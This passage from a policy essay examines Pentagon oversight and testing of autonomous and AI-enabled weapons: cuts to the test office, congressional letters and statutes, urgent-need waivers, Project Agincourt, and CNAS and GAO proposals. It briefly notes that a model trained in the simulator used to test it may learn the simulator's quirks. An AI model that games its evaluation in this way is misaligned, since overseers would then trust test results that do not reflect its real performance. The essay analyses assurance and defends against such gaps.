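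Hegseth may have been right that the office did some redundant work. Its list had grown from 237 programmes in 2021, and some may not have needed a Pentagon review on top of their own service's. However, according to the letter, by May 2026 the department had provided neither a justification for the reorganisation nor the analysis of its effects that Congress had required. The office's annual reports are also no longer public, so outsiders have lost a simple way to see whether its work has suffered.

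### What Congress has done

Congress responded mainly with a funding requirement in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, meant to protect the office's budget. According to the letter, GAO's audit shows that the department is not meeting this requirement. The same act also narrowed the office's work by creating the alternative pathway for software.

Oversight also has a gap in the middle tier of acquisition, a fast route for prototypes and for weapons that are nearly ready to produce. In February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 of these programmes were on the test office's oversight list. GAO reported concern that the services might use the route to avoid operational tests, and asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes and classified ones. An explicit requirement would help because the director could cite a legal duty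 when asking for staff.

The Senate's draft act for fiscal 2027 would put some of the testing rules in Directive 3000.09 into law, NOTUS reported. The department can rewrite a directive by itself but not a statute, so the act would protect those rules from the update the White House ordered in June.

Individual members of Congress have mostly written letters. In June 2026, the Office of Senator Gallego (2026) published six questions to Hegseth about the updated directive and asked for answers within two weeks. He asked about friendly fire, and whether adversaries might deliberately cause incidents with autonomous weapons so that an ally would close its bases to American forces. He also asked whether allies know when such weapons cross their territory, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has its own staff for preventing civilian harm. The answer to the last question is perhaps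 the easiest to check, because staff can be counted. But the department has no legal duty to answer one senator's letter. A committee has more leverage because it can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and write conditions into a budget.

In September three more Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, complained that agencies had put AI adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance, according to Military Times.

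### Waivers for urgent military need

The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon for urgent military need. The weapon still needs a legal review, and the testing requirements of Directive 3000.09 still apply, but senior officials no longer have to verify the tests before the weapon reaches the troops.

A provision like this is reasonable. If an enemy starts using a new drone that no approved weapon can stop, the response should not wait a month for three senior officials to find time for a review. But the directive does not define urgency or set an end date for a waiver. A need may be urgent in March and routine by September, yet the weapon could stay in service without anyone completing the review. The time-limited approvals in the counter-drone memorandum are a better model, because someone has to renew them.

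The department has not published how many reviews it has held or how many waivers it has granted. The most informative public statement still dates from before 2023, when the official responsible for the directive said that no part of the department had triggered the full process. A low number of reviews could mean the forces were building few such weapons or designing weapons to fit the exemptions.

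The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025 requires the department to report annually to the defence committees in Congress, until 2029, on the lethal autonomous weapons that it has approved and deployed, including those that received waivers. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the department to notify the committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so they may learn of a change before the public does. But an annual report can reach them many months after a waiver, by which time the weapon may have fired thousands of times. A notice within a few days of a waiver, classified if necessary, would let a committee ask questions while the answers could still affect how the forces use the weapon.

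### The case for speed

In February 2005, US Marine commanders in Iraq urgently requested 1,169 vehicles designed to survive roadside bombs. The Pentagon made such vehicles its top buying priority only in 2007. Roadside bombs were the main killer of American troops in those years, and soldiers died in lighter vehicles that the new ones would have replaced. Nobody officially attributed these deaths to a slow procedure, though they might have blamed a lack of testing if an untested vehicle had caught fire. Officials therefore tend to fear the risks of acting more than those of waiting.

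The enemy may also have changed by the time a test report is ready. Suppose the enemy modifies its drones every eight weeks. If a test takes six weeks, its result is current for only two, and if it takes ten, the result is always out of date. Units in combat face the latest drones and jamming, as well as real fatigue, and a unit that fires 50 interceptors a week may learn things it could not have learned on a test range.

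The strongest argument for fielding quickly may be that the existing way of fighting has often never passed the same test. Suppose crews without AI shoot at five friendly aircraft in a deployment, and crews with it shoot at three. A rule that allows only two would keep the new system out of service, and crews would go on shooting at five. Assurance should compare a new system with what soldiers would otherwise use, as well as with an ideal.

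These arguments justify accepting more risk in a war, and they are strong arguments against any test that takes a year. They are weaker arguments for having fewer testers. The Pentagon's inspector general found that the Marine Corps' development command had neither sought money for the vehicles nor put the request to the body that decides on requirements. Cutting the test office would not have delivered them any sooner. If tests go out of date quickly, an army needs to test more often, which takes more people. Someone also has to measure crews both with and without AI to know that those with it make three mistakes instead of five.

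### Letting combat decide

Project Agincourt is Hegseth's plan for a new command for drones and robotics. According to MeriTalk, its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote in an open letter of 19 October 2026 that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems grow and which the department cuts. New systems "will not be declared ready on paper", and commanders in each region are to choose their own mix of weapons.

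Much of this agrees with the case for acceptance tests. A system that fails in the hands of ordinary troops should lose its funding, however good its paperwork, and commanders in the Pacific probably do need different drones from those in Europe. The letter also promises strict control of spending, which is easier if someone is willing to end a programme. The letter does not specify when operational testing will begin.

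Whether the plan works depends on how the competitions are scored. Suppose a contest sends 90 attacking drones and ten friendly aircraft towards a base. One system destroys everything, including all ten friendly aircraft. Another destroys 85 attackers and spares all ten. If the judges count only destroyed attackers, the first system wins 90 to 85. Organisers may also leave out friendly aircraft, because including them makes a contest more expensive and less impressive to watch. An organiser could fix both problems cheaply by including friendly aircraft and using the same kind of pass rule as an acceptance test, with separate limits for missed attackers and wrong engagements.

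The schedule leaves little time to work out such rules. Vincent reports that a 30 November memo directed the project's staff to consult Congress by the end of December on the powers the new command would need. According to the memo, the Secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation. Delegation might let the command start on time, but it would also reduce Congress's chance to attach conditions on testing.

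### What combat evidence misses

Combat reveals mistaken refusals to fire much more reliably than mistaken shots. If an operator refuses to fire at an attacking drone, it hits the base and everyone knows, but if she shoots down a harmless aircraft, the wreckage may fall behind enemy lines and the log will record a success. A crew that learns only from the mistakes it hears about will gradually approve more targets. It will seem to be gaining experience, even though it is refusing less often and its control is weakening.

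The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 came to light because Britain and the US Navy knew their aircraft were missing. Nobody tracks hobby drones or farmers' trucks that way. In the Minab case, the dead children and ruined school made the mistake impossible to overlook, and journalists and United Nations investigators had strong reasons to pursue it. A mistaken strike on an empty warehouse would probably attract no attention.

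An army that expands whichever system has the lower recorded error rate can choose the worse one. In a hypothetical example, two systems each carry out 1,000 engagements. The first makes 50 wrong ones, but its logs are poor and the army discovers only ten, so its recorded error rate is 1%. The second makes 20 wrong ones and keeps complete recordings, from which analysts find all 20, so its recorded rate is 2%. The army would expand the first system, which makes two and a half times as many mistakes, and its maker would have a commercial reason to keep poor logs.

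Commanders also choose when and where to use a weapon. If a careful commander switches the system off at dusk or near a civilian airport, its record will look excellent because it excludes the difficult cases. Another commander who sees that record might use the system at dusk. Field data should therefore include when and why people switched the system off.

Combat data are still the best source of information on new enemy tactics, natural errors and realistic timing, which testers need for the next trial. But to estimate how often the system is wrong, reviewers from outside the unit and the company have to audit a random sample of engagements. If a system's future funding depends on its record, a commander who likes it has another reason not to look for mistakes.

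The two kinds of evidence also differ morally. Missing a seeded error in a simulator hurts nobody, but a wrong engagement in combat may kill people who never agreed to take part in an experiment. Armies can still learn from combat, as all of them do, but people should not die because of a fault that a one-day trial could have revealed.

### How much faster could testing be?

Two months before the cut to the test office, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Safe and Effective* (2025), which proposes ways to test military AI more efficiently. It recommends identifying the systems that need special attention by the features that make them hard to test, instead of arguing over a definition of AI. It also recommends that contracts require disclosure of which parts of a system use AI, so that testers do not discover "hidden AI" late. Both measures would let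 a small staff concentrate on the systems that need special attention.

Another proposal is to give testers and contractors common, validated simulation tools so that each programme does not have to build its own, which could save months. An authority would still need to withhold some scenarios and simulator runs from contractors, because a model trained in the same simulator used to test it may just learn the simulator's quirks.

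CNAS also wants operators to work with developers from an early stage. They could point out a hidden menu or a confusing symbol while it is still easy to change. But by the end they will know the system far better than ordinary crews do, so they should not take the acceptance test.

The proposal to keep revising performance measures as a project develops needs a similar limit. The revisions have to stop before the acceptance trials begin. They make sense during development because engineers often discover that a technical score has little to do with success in the field.

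CNAS says that a failed test of an uncrewed aircraft puts fewer lives at risk than a failed test of a crewed one, and recommends adapting test safety rules to reflect this. That could allow more ambitious live trials, as long as people on the ground stay out of range. CNAS also recommends turning the principles of responsible AI into measures that testers can use. GAO's finding that four officials had no aligned requirements suggests that this work was unfinished.

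In a December 2025 study of testing, GAO came to a similar conclusion about speed. It compared the Pentagon's rules with the practices of companies that develop complex products quickly, and made 13 recommendations for earlier and more frequent testing. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies*. In their August letter, members of Congress said the department had carried out none of the recommendations.

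The crew trials can be short. The counter-drone crews have to catch 90% of wrong labels, which testers can check with 29 independent trials and no failures. Suppose the army has five simulators, and each of 29 crews spends 50 minutes checking 100 outputs that include one wrong label. The trials would need six rounds, which would take five hours. Crews tested in the morning must not talk to those tested in the afternoon. Even if crews missed only 1% of wrong labels, they would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. A session this short also can't measure fatigue. But even with a separate trial at dusk and another under jamming, the testing would take only three days.

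Most of the delay would come from finding the crews, building the simulator and collecting realistic errors. A permanent test unit could do all of that before the contractor delivers the software. The unit would cost money even in months when it had nothing urgent to test, and a department looking for savings would be most likely to close it then.

Britain will need similar preparation. Its *Strategic Defence Review* (2025) set a goal of signing contracts for commercial technology within three months, and the government plans to deliver in 2027 a "digital targeting web" that connects sensors with weapons. Vetting a new assurance firm can take longer than three months. If the ministry starts looking for an outside assessor only when it signs the contract, the system may be in use before the assessor is allowed to see it.
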